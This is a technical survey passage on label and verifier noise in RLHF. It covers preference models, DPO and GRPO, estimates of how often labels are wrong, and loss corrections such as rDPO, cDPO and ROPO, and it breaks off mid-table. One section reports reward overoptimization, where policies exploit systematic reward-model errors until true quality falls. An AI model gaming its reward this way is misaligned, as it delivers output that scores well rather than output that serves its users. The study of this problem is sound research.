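# Correcting noisy rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the evidence that it works at scale

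## How human feedback becomes a reward, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF is part of post-training, which includes everything developers do to shape a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. A newer variant replaces the learned score with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key.

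All of these rewards contain mistakes. For example, a tired rater may pick the worse answer, and a checker that expects "0.5" can reject "1/2". Researchers have proposed many ways to detect and correct for such errors, and have tested most of them on models of up to about 8 billion parameters. It is far less clear whether the corrections help in the much larger and messier training runs behind commercial models.

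### From a comparison to an update

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which most later work follows. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which was a language model of 6 billion parameters altered to output a single number instead of text.

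The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a gap of 2 means that the higher-scoring response wins 88% of the time. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

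This formula already includes some noise. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) spells out the standard derivation, in which each annotator has a private value for each response, adds a random amount to it when judging, and picks the response with the larger total. The standard loss therefore allows for raters sometimes choosing the worse response, mostly when the two are close, but not for careless slips on easy pairs. It also fits one scoring function to everyone's labels, as though all annotators shared the same values.

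Labeling mistakes on easy pairs hurt because the loss is steep there. Its slope with respect to the score gap has size $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the score of the response labeled better minus the score of the other. If the reward model already ranks a pair correctly by 3 points, a correct label gives a slope of size 0.05. Swapping the label changes the gap to -3, which gives a slope of size 0.95, about twenty times as large, and pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

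In the last step the language model itself, now called the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, boils the whole family of algorithms down to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes response $y$ more likely. $\Psi$ is usually an advantage, or how much better the response scored than the average for its prompt. Training makes the response more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, so errors that change its sign matter most.

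InstructGPT used a member of this family named PPO, and the team did not let it chase the score freely. The policy maximized

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give two reasons for this KL penalty. It preserves variety in the answers, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason is an admission that the reward model is not accurate everywhere.

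### DPO, GRPO and automatic checkers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out the steps, the policy that maximizes reward minus KL penalty has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $Z(x)$ a normalizing constant. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves the loss

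$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big).$$

Here $s_w$ is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the response labeled better, $s_l$ is the same log ratio for the other response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training.

DPO is therefore ordinary supervised training on comparisons. A swapped label affects the policy directly, because there is no reward model to average it with the labels on similar comparisons.

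Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the reward but changes how the advantage is computed. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this division inflates advantages on prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong. With a perfect checker, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect. If the checker passes one of them by mistake, that wrong response gets an advantage of about 2.6, while a correct response in a group with four right and four wrong gets only 1. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, so these two advantages become 0.875 and 0.5.

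GRPO became popular together with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward is 1 if a response passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. The verifier may match a final answer against a key, run a program against unit tests, or use another language model as a judge. RLVR is relevant to human feedback, even though it needs no human preferences at this point, because a verifier's error has the same form as a rater's. In both cases the recorded bit is the opposite of the true one, and the policy update treats them alike. Verifier errors are also easier to study, because researchers can independently establish the answer to a mathematics problem. Much of the recent work on correcting rewards comes from RLVR. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found 58 studies that measure, analyze or mitigate verifier errors.

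### Four things called noise

A mislabeled comparison is the simplest of the four problems called noise. The rater picked one response but would have picked the other with more care or time. The error is in a single record, and reviewing that comparison again can correct it.

A reward model's error is harder to remove. After training, the model gives the same response the same wrong score every time, so scoring it again doesn't reveal the error. Perfect labels would not remove the problem either, because a finite set of comparisons doesn't fully determine the score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyzes a setting in which every label follows the true reward, and the true reward still rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. Adding Bradley–Terry noise to the labels does not change this law.

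Verifiers make both random and systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given whether the response is truly correct, nothing else about the prompt or response affects its probability. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its layout or a particular word. Verifiers also differ in whether they more often accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. In the studies Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7 to 14% of correct ones on average. On MATH-500, a standard problem set, a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The answer key can also be wrong. In one sample of database-query questions, 62% had annotation errors.

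Finally, disagreement between people who want different things is also called noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word for variation that hides a true label, such as lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and counts disagreement rooted in beliefs and experience as signal. By that definition, much of what the field calls noise is signal. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with three to five labels per comparison. Leaving out ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed on 39% of comparisons in one and 24% in the other. They read samples of these disagreements by hand and found that differences in length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, and mistakes in the responses in only 14% and 24%. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on these data gave the two responses scores about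 as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they were unanimous, even when the training data included every annotator's label. When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, relabeling the pair corrects no error and only changes whose taste the reward model learns.

### The statistical forms of an error

Correction methods mostly ignore where an error came from and make an assumption about its probability instead.

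Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. Experimenters can create it by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a fixed share of comparisons chosen at random, a protocol that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as standard. Uniform noise is also the mildest case. If a fraction $p$ of careful raters would prefer response A, the recorded fraction is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, this is on the same side of 50% as $p$, so with enough data the ranking stays the same and only the score gaps shrink.

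Class-conditional noise allows a different error rate for each value of the true reward. If $r^*$ is the true binary reward and $\tilde r$ is the recorded one, the false positive rate is $P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0)$ and the false negative rate is $P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$. Separate rates are useful for describing verifiers, which often err mainly in one direction. They mean little for comparisons, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and swapping them turns one kind of error into the other.

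Under instance-dependent noise, the probability that a label is wrong varies with the example. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write it as $\rho(x) = P(r \neq r^* \mid x)$, where $x$ now stands for a prompt together with a response. *CleanRM* (2026) gives every example its own false negative and false positive rates. Instance-dependent noise is more realistic but harder to handle, because $\rho(x)$ can exceed one half for some examples even when the average is low. Most labels for those examples are wrong, and collecting more from the same raters reinforces the error. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report an example from Anthropic, where crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

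### How often the labels are wrong

Nobody observes the true preference, so the usual evidence of labeling error is how often two people agree, which would be 50% of the time by chance. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which studied summaries of Reddit posts, reported 72% agreement among its labelers.

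It is tempting to convert such a figure into an error rate. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that two raters each err with probability $e$, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73,$$

which gives $e \approx 0.16$. On this reading about one label in six is wrong.

Converting an agreement rate into an error rate is fragile because it depends on assumptions about why raters agree or disagree. If raters instead always get 46% of comparisons right and guess on the other 54%, they still agree 73% of the time ($0.46 + 0.54/2$), but the average error rate is 27%. Shared mistakes also break the calculation, since two crowdworkers who both fall for a dead link agree perfectly. And if people truly differ in what they want, the error rate could be zero. If everyone wants the same thing on 46% of comparisons and the population splits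 evenly on the rest, agreement is again 73%, even though every label accurately reports what that rater wanted.

The two explanations imply different limits on how accurately a reward model can predict individual labels. If each label is wrong 16% of the time at random, a perfect reward model would predict 84% of them. If 54% of comparisons are toss-ups, it would predict only 73%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers whose data they were trained on, which is well below the first limit but close to the second.

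In the summarization data, on comparisons with several labels, taking the majority of three raised labelers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Constant, independent errors would predict a rise to about 78%, and evenly split preferences would predict no rise, so labelers seem to favor one summary in most of those pairs. The numbers can't show whether that summary is the correct choice or just the more popular one, because a population that splits 83 to 17 on every pair produces exactly the same results as one that errs 17% of the time. Researchers on the project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, which suggests that many disagreements were oversights, unless the discussion simply persuaded someone to adopt another's preference. Preference datasets seldom allow a finer diagnosis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes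 that they typically record the prompt, the responses and the label, so an analyst cannot see who judged or in what condition.

Researchers have most often tried to estimate label errors in HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's project. Bai and colleagues compared their own judgments with those of the crowdworkers, whom they had selected for the quality of their writing and never filtered by agreement. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the data and looked for comparisons where the average score gap contradicted the label. Pan and colleagues' correction method relies on optimal transport, but they made their estimate with Cleanlab, which flags items whose label conflicts with a classifier's predictions. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), annotators checked whether preferred answers were factually accurate.

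| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker pick the same response, about 320 comparisons | about 63% |
| Wang and colleagues | Comparisons whose label ten reward models contradict on average | about 25% |
| Pan and colleagues | Items flagged by Cleanlab, out of 321,600 | 38.97% |
| *Wait, that's not an option* | Preferred answers with a factual error, 50 examples | over 40% |

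The 38.97% appears to be a share of single responses marked good or bad, not the share of comparisons that were reversed. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons, and the 321,600 items are roughly twice that. When responses are judged alone, a good one that lost to a better one looks mislabeled, and so does a poor one that beat something worse. In the same analysis, SHP, another collection of comparisons, had a rate of 47.77%, while three datasets with ratings of individual responses had far lower rates: UltraFeedback at 6.09%, HelpSteer at 3.58% and PKU-SafeRLHF at 1.44%. The format of the data probably explains much of the gap. The factual check doesn't measure reversed comparisons either, because both responses to a prompt can be wrong and the rater may still have picked the better one.

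The best-supported estimate of the error rate in human comparisons is about 25%. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel held-out comparisons, it agreed with the human label on only 16.4% of the 500 that their reward models contradicted most strongly, and on 95.6% of the 500 that the models supported most strongly. *RLTHF* (2025), which used a single reward model in much the same way, also arrived at 25%. Bai and colleagues found 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, which would imply an error rate of 24 to 25% if both groups erred equally often and independently. All three calculations count minority preferences as errors. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample of 320 comparisons was unrepresentative, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

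### What optimization does to an error

A score that is wrong a quarter of the time can still rank ordinary answers fairly well, but its errors become a problem when a system searches for high-scoring answers.

The simplest such search is to draw several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues collected about 54,000 of their comparisons from a system that did this, most often with 16 responses. If all 16 are equally good and each score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the response with the largest error gets the top score. The largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77, so the selected response is overrated by about 1.8 standard deviations, even though the scores are unbiased across the group. With 100 responses, it is overrated by 2.5 standard deviations. If true quality varies as much as the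 error does, the top-scoring response of 16 scores about 2.5 above average, and half of that advantage reflects true quality.

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over thousands of updates, and it also changes what the policy writes. Random errors partly cancel across many responses, but a systematic error gives the same undeserved reward each time the feature that triggers it appears, so that feature becomes more common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by training policies against weaker proxies of a "gold" reward model that stood in for the truth. The gap between the proxy and gold scores grew, and the gold score peaked and then declined. Larger policies showed about the same gap as smaller ones. In that setup, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting model, so it is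 a doubtful substitute for fixing the reward.

Bai and colleagues saw a similar divergence with human data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one model while also scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for optimization gave higher scores than the held-out model. This test is lenient, since both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers and share any mistakes those workers had in common.

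The error rate also rises as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models ranked pairs less accurately when both responses scored highly. In the summarization project, agreement between researchers fell from about 80% on the easiest comparisons to about 65% when both summaries came from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning. Verifiers can have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. An error rate measured on a fixed dataset before training is therefore likely to be too low for the responses the policy later writes.

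## Correcting the loss when the error rate is known

Correcting a training loss is easiest when errors occur at random and the developer knows the error rate. Neither condition quite holds for human comparisons, but this ideal case shows the most that a correction can achieve, and more realistic methods build on its formulas.

### An unbiased loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) solved the problem for ordinary two-way classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Each example has a true label, +1 or -1. Noise flips a true +1 with probability $\rho_+$ and a true -1 with probability $\rho_-$, and the learner sees only the result. Let $\ell(t,y)$ be the loss for making prediction $t$ when the label is $y$. The aim is to find a replacement $\tilde\ell$ whose average over the noise equals the loss on the true label. This gives one equation for each true label:

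$$(1-\rho_+)\,\tilde\ell(t,+1) + \rho_+\,\tilde\ell(t,-1) = \ell(t,+1),$$

$$(1-\rho_-)\,\tilde\ell(t,-1) + \rho_-\,\tilde\ell(t,+1) = \ell(t,-1).$$

In the first equation the truth is +1, so the learner sees +1 with probability $1-\rho_+$ and -1 otherwise. To solve the pair, multiply the first equation by $1-\rho_-$ and the second by $\rho_+$, then subtract. The terms in $\tilde\ell(t,-1)$ cancel, which leaves

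$$\tilde\ell(t,+1) = \frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell(t,+1) - \rho_+\,\ell(t,-1)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

The formula for a recorded -1 is the same with the signs swapped. The correction takes the loss for the recorded label, subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label, and scales up the result. The two error rates must sum to less than 1. As their sum approaches 1, the labels become less informative and the scaling factor grows without bound.

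Comparisons need only one rate. Let $z$ be the score gap and $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ the usual Bradley–Terry loss. With flip rate $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the error rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the model scores the truly better response 2 points higher. The loss on a clean label would be 0.13. The corrected loss is -0.54 if the recorded label is right and 2.79 if it is wrong, which gives the same average, $0.8 \times (-0.54) + 0.2 \times 2.79 \approx 0.13$. But the standard deviation is 1.33, about ten times the clean loss, so the correction works only as an average over many comparisons.

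### DPO, cDPO and rDPO

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied this correction to direct preference optimization (DPO) and called the result robust DPO (rDPO). The paper compared rDPO with plain DPO and with conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. cDPO is a form of label smoothing that treats each recorded label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of as certain. Wang and colleagues used the same loss to train reward models.

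All three methods move the policy in the same direction, raising the probability of the response labeled better and lowering that of the other. They differ in the weight they put on the gradient, which depends on $p = \sigma(z)$, the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The last three columns use $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Method | Loss | Gradient weight | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.1$ |
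|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\ell(z)$ | $1-p$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| cDPO | $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(z)+\varepsilon\ell(-z)$ | $1-p-\varepsilon$ | 0.3 | -0.1 | 0.7 |
| rDPO | $\dfrac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell(z)-\varepsilon\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | $1-p+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 0.83 | 0.43 | 1.23 |

The weights have this simple form because $\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + z$, which turns cDPO's loss into $\ell(z) + \varepsilon z$ and rDPO's into $\ell(z) - \varepsilon z/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Relative to DPO, cDPO therefore penalizes large gaps and rDPO rewards them. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, cDPO's gradient raises the model's confidence in a label up to 80% and lowers it beyond that. rDPO's gradient always raises it, since its weight stays above one third however confident the model becomes.

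The corrected loss pushes harder than DPO on every label, including the wrong ones, but on average its push matches what DPO would apply to clean labels. Suppose a comparison has a clear winner, to which the model gives 90%, and one label in five is wrong. Right labels push the model up with weight 0.43 and wrong ones push it down with weight 1.23, so the average push is 0.1 upward, the same as DPO's on a clean label. DPO on the noisy labels gives $0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = -0.1$, which moves the model back toward 80%. cDPO moves it further, to 68%, because the noise has already pulled the preference toward 50% and smoothing pulls it again. cDPO protects against overconfidence in single labels, but it doesn't undo the noise.

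rDPO's cancellation requires many similar comparisons that the model cannot fit separately. Preference datasets often label each pair only once, and a large model can memorize individual labels. Nothing then offsets the stronger push on a swapped label, and the corrected loss can fall without limit as the gap grows.

### Why uniform errors rarely change the ranking

The case for correcting uniform noise is weaker than it first looks because, given enough data, such noise shrinks score gaps without reversing any pair that raters compared. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, proved that when DPO's loss reaches its minimum on data with uniform flips, the model's preference probability is

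$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

instead of the true probability $P$. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a 90% preference becomes 74%.

Small reward gaps shrink by a factor of about $1-2\varepsilon$, or 0.6 here. Large ones shrink more, because the noisy preference can never exceed 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. Much of this shrinkage is easy to undo without estimating the error rate. The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so multiplying all gaps by 0.6 has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 0.06 to 0.1. A developer who tunes $\beta$ on final performance therefore already compensates for some of the noise.

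Natarajan and colleagues found the same thing in classification. Their second correction method weights mistakes on the two labels differently, and it reduces to the uncorrected classifier when both flip rates are equal. On a standard two-dimensional dataset, that classifier scored 88.5% with 40% of the training labels flipped and 90.8% with none flipped.

The one exception involves responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose that response A beats D by 4 points, B beats C by 1.5, and C beats D by 1.5. B is then 3 points above D, so A is better than B. At a flip rate of 0.2, a reward model fitted to unlimited noisy labels on just these three pairs would shrink the 4-point gap to 1.32 and each 1.5-point gap to 0.80. That would place B 1.61 points above D, and therefore ahead of A. A correction with the right flip rate would restore the order. The size of this effect in real datasets is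 unclear, since it depends on which responses are compared with each other and how lopsided those comparisons are.

### The cost in data

Even a perfect correction cannot recover the information that noise destroys. How much one label reveals about a score gap (its Fisher information) is the squared slope of the label's probability with respect to the gap, divided by the label's variance. For a nearly even comparison the slope and the variance are both 1/4. Flips multiply the slope by $1-2\varepsilon$ and leave the variance at 1/4, so a noisy label is worth

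$$(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

of a clean one. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ that is 0.36, and about 2.8 noisy labels replace one clean label. At 25% it takes four, and at 40% it takes 25. Lopsided comparisons lose more. When the true preference is 90%, flips at a rate of 0.2 also double the variance, and a noisy label is worth only 0.17 of a clean one.

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the same factor applies to the policy. To guarantee a policy equally close to the best one, rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. Their proof assumes that the policy's scores are linear in a fixed set of features and that the starting model's responses cover those features well. For a full neural network, their bound on the error does not shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

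### Losses that need no exact rate

rDPO needs a value for $\varepsilon$, which developers seldom have. Two other losses avoid the requirement by giving less weight to comparisons whose labels the model contradicts.

Dr. DPO (distributionally robustified DPO) weights each comparison by an exponential function of how well its label fits the model, relative to the average over the data. A temperature parameter sets how sharply the weights differ. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this weighting fails a formal standard of robustness, which requires a swapped comparison's influence on the trained model to vanish as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong. When a single swapped comparison contaminates the data, its relative weight is 1, the same as in plain DPO.

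ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, adds a second term to DPO's loss. The term is $1-p$, the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the recorded label. Its useful property is that its values for the two possible labels always sum to 1. If $L$ is the term's value under the true label, flips at rate $\varepsilon$ change its average to

$$(1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon(1-L) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)L.$$

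For any error rate below one half, whatever minimizes $L$ also minimizes this average, so the correction doesn't require knowing the rate. However, this term ignores the strength of a preference. Minimizing it pushes every probability to 0 or 1, so a 51% majority counts the same as a unanimous one. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues kept some of the DPO loss, so their method is not fully tolerant to noise.

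The combined gradient weight in ROPO is proportional to $(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the label and $\alpha$ sets the share of the added term. With ROPO's $\alpha = 14$, the weight is about 1 when the model is undecided, 0.54 when the model gives the label 10%, and close to 0.25 when the model is sure the label is wrong. DPO instead gives its largest weight to labels the model is sure are wrong. The full ROPO method also discards the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss and generates new responses for the discarded prompts, so its results don't show the effect of the loss alone.

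### Results with added errors and with ordinary data

rDPO works very well under the conditions that its derivation assumes. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the 10,000 training comparisons at random. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's average reward was 0.99, equal to that of DPO on clean data. DPO on the noisy data reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. Using the corrected loss to train a reward model for PPO raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with Llama-2-7B, the advantage was smaller: rDPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%.

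Liang and colleagues tested the methods under less favorable conditions, with two 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets. They flipped 0, 20 or 40% of the labels, in addition to any errors already in the data, and GPT-4 judged the outputs against fixed reference answers. The table shows win rates averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
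|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.3% | 59.3% | 55.3% |
| cDPO | 59.9% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| rDPO | 63.4% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| ROPO | 74.9% | 74.1% | 73.0% |

rDPO lost to DPO in all six combinations without added flips, won three and lost three with 20% added, and won all six with 40%. The cDPO figures are less trustworthy, because the formula printed in the paper gives the larger weight to the reversed label. If the code did the same, it trained the model in the wrong direction. ROPO's lead comes mainly from parts other than its loss, at least in the one setting where the team tested the parts separately (Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback). There, the loss alone scored 89.2% without added flips, compared with 90.6% for DPO, and 86.3% with 40% added, compared with 82.7% for DPO.

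*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reports the most extensive retests of cDPO and rDPO on unaltered data, alongside its own method, which estimates whether each label is right, reversed or a tie. The team trained models on UltraFeedback and measured how often a reward model preferred their answers to those of plain DPO, so 50% means no difference. With Qwen2.5-7B, cDPO won 48.6% of the time on UltraFeedback's test prompts and rDPO won 47.3%. Neither figure shows that the method is worse than DPO, because DPO itself, when retrained with different random seeds, averaged 46.9% against the original run, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The wider results are still discouraging, since across three models and seven test sets cDPO scored below 50% in 18 of 21 cases and rDPO in 14.

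Cho and colleagues also compared methods on four training datasets with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each entry is an average win rate against DPO trained on the same data.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% |

Dr. DPO performs about the same as DPO. ROPO is the best of the three on UltraFeedback but by far the worst on HH-Golden and Nectar, so its strong results in the original paper don't carry over to every dataset. rDPO's one large win, on HH-Golden, is hard to attribute to noise correction because that dataset's labels should rarely be wrong. HH-Golden takes Anthropic's prompts and replaces the preferred answers with higher-quality ones. rDPO probably gained there because it keeps training the model toward the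 better answers after DPO's gradient has become small.

These retests leave some doubt about rDPO. Cho and colleagues don't state which flip rate they assumed, and in their list of baselines they cite a different method, which controls for length, under the name rDPO. Even with 30% of labels flipped at random, rDPO did not beat DPO in their tests, winning 48.1% of the time on Nectar and 41.5% on ORPO-mix. This contradicts the two earlier papers, and a poorly chosen flip rate could explain the difference.

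### What a wrong rate does

Suppose that the true flip rate is $\eta$ and the developer assumes $\varepsilon$. Setting rDPO's average gradient to zero shows where training settles:

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{1-2\eta}{1-2\varepsilon}\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If the assumed rate matches the true rate, the model learns the true preference. If the assumed rate is too low, some of the shrinkage remains, which is no worse than plain DPO. Assuming too high a rate does more damage. With a true rate of 0.1 and an assumed rate of 0.2, the correction multiplies each preference's distance from 50% by 1.33, so any preference stronger than 87.5% gets a target above 100%. No finite gap can reach such a target, so training keeps widening the gap. This may be why rDPO trailed DPO in Liang and colleagues' tests without added flips. They tuned $\varepsilon$, but apparently tried nothing below 0.1.

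Natarajan and colleagues found that their method's accuracy with misspecified error rates was mostly close to its accuracy with the correct ones. This is less reassuring for language models, because classification accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, and a wrong uniform rate moves preferences closer to or further from 50% without moving them across it. A policy trained on the same preferences also depends on how far they are from 50%.

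Natarajan et al. and Chowdhury et al. both propose choosing the rate by cross-validation, which has a related weakness. If the held-out labels contain the same noise, a model that has learned the noisy preferences predicts them best, so the validation loss tends to be lowest at $\varepsilon = 0$. Developers need clean labels or a separate measure of quality to choose the rate well.

Setting $\varepsilon$ to the 25% error rate estimated for human comparisons would probably overcorrect, because that estimate includes errors on close calls, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. Only the remaining errors belong in $\varepsilon$.

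A single error rate is the wrong model if errors depend on content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main objection. If half the comparisons are easy, with a flip rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a rate of 35%, the average is 20%. But rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ makes the easy preferences 1.5 times as strong as they should be and the hard ones half as strong. It fails more seriously where most labels are wrong, as with the broken web links that Anthropic's crowdworkers favored. If raters choose the worse response 60% of the time, DPO learns to give the better one a 40% chance of winning, and rDPO with the same $\varepsilon$ lowers that to 33%.

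## Estimating an error rate for each comparison

If errors depend on content, the natural remedy is to give every comparison its own flip rate. This barely changes the formulas for correcting a loss, but the rates are hard to estimate because noisy labels alone don't determine them.

### Why more labels don't settle the matter

Suppose that 60% of the labels on one pair favor response A. Since flips at rate $\varepsilon$ turn a true preference $P$ into a recorded share of $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$, many combinations give 60%:

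| True preference for A | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0% |
| 75% | 30% |
| 90% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40% |
| 0% | 60% |

A policy should learn a slight preference for A in the first case, a very strong preference for A in the fourth, and a very strong preference for B in the last. Asking more people doesn't help tell these cases apart, because each new label favors A with probability 0.6 in all of them.

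The same problem arises in ordinary classification. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) notes that flip rates can't be identified without some constraint when they vary by example. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three noisy labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify them, provided that each label carries some information about the truth. But all three labels must report the same hidden truth, which isn't the case when raters have different tastes.

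Every method therefore needs an assumption or some outside information. According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), earlier classification methods assumed a maximum error rate, assumed that errors depend on parts of an example, or required extra knowledge of the flip rates. The methods for language models rely on different assumptions.

### Predicting errors from features of the pair

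FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), from Xu and colleagues, assumes that a few visible features predict how likely a label is to be wrong. It uses three measures of each response: its length, its log-probability under the policy, and its implicit reward, which is the quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from DPO's loss. For each measure, it computes the average of the two responses and the absolute difference between them. A logistic regression turns these six numbers into a flip rate $\varepsilon$ for the pair. Swapping the two responses leaves all six unchanged, so the flip rate measures how error-prone the pair is, regardless of which response was labeled better.

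With $p$ as the probability that the policy gives to the recorded label, the loss is

$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)\big).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the chance of seeing that label once errors have had their effect. Relative to DPO, the loss multiplies the gradient weight $1-p$ by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)p}{(1-2\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon}.$$

| Estimated flip rate | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.1$ |
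|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as DPO) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
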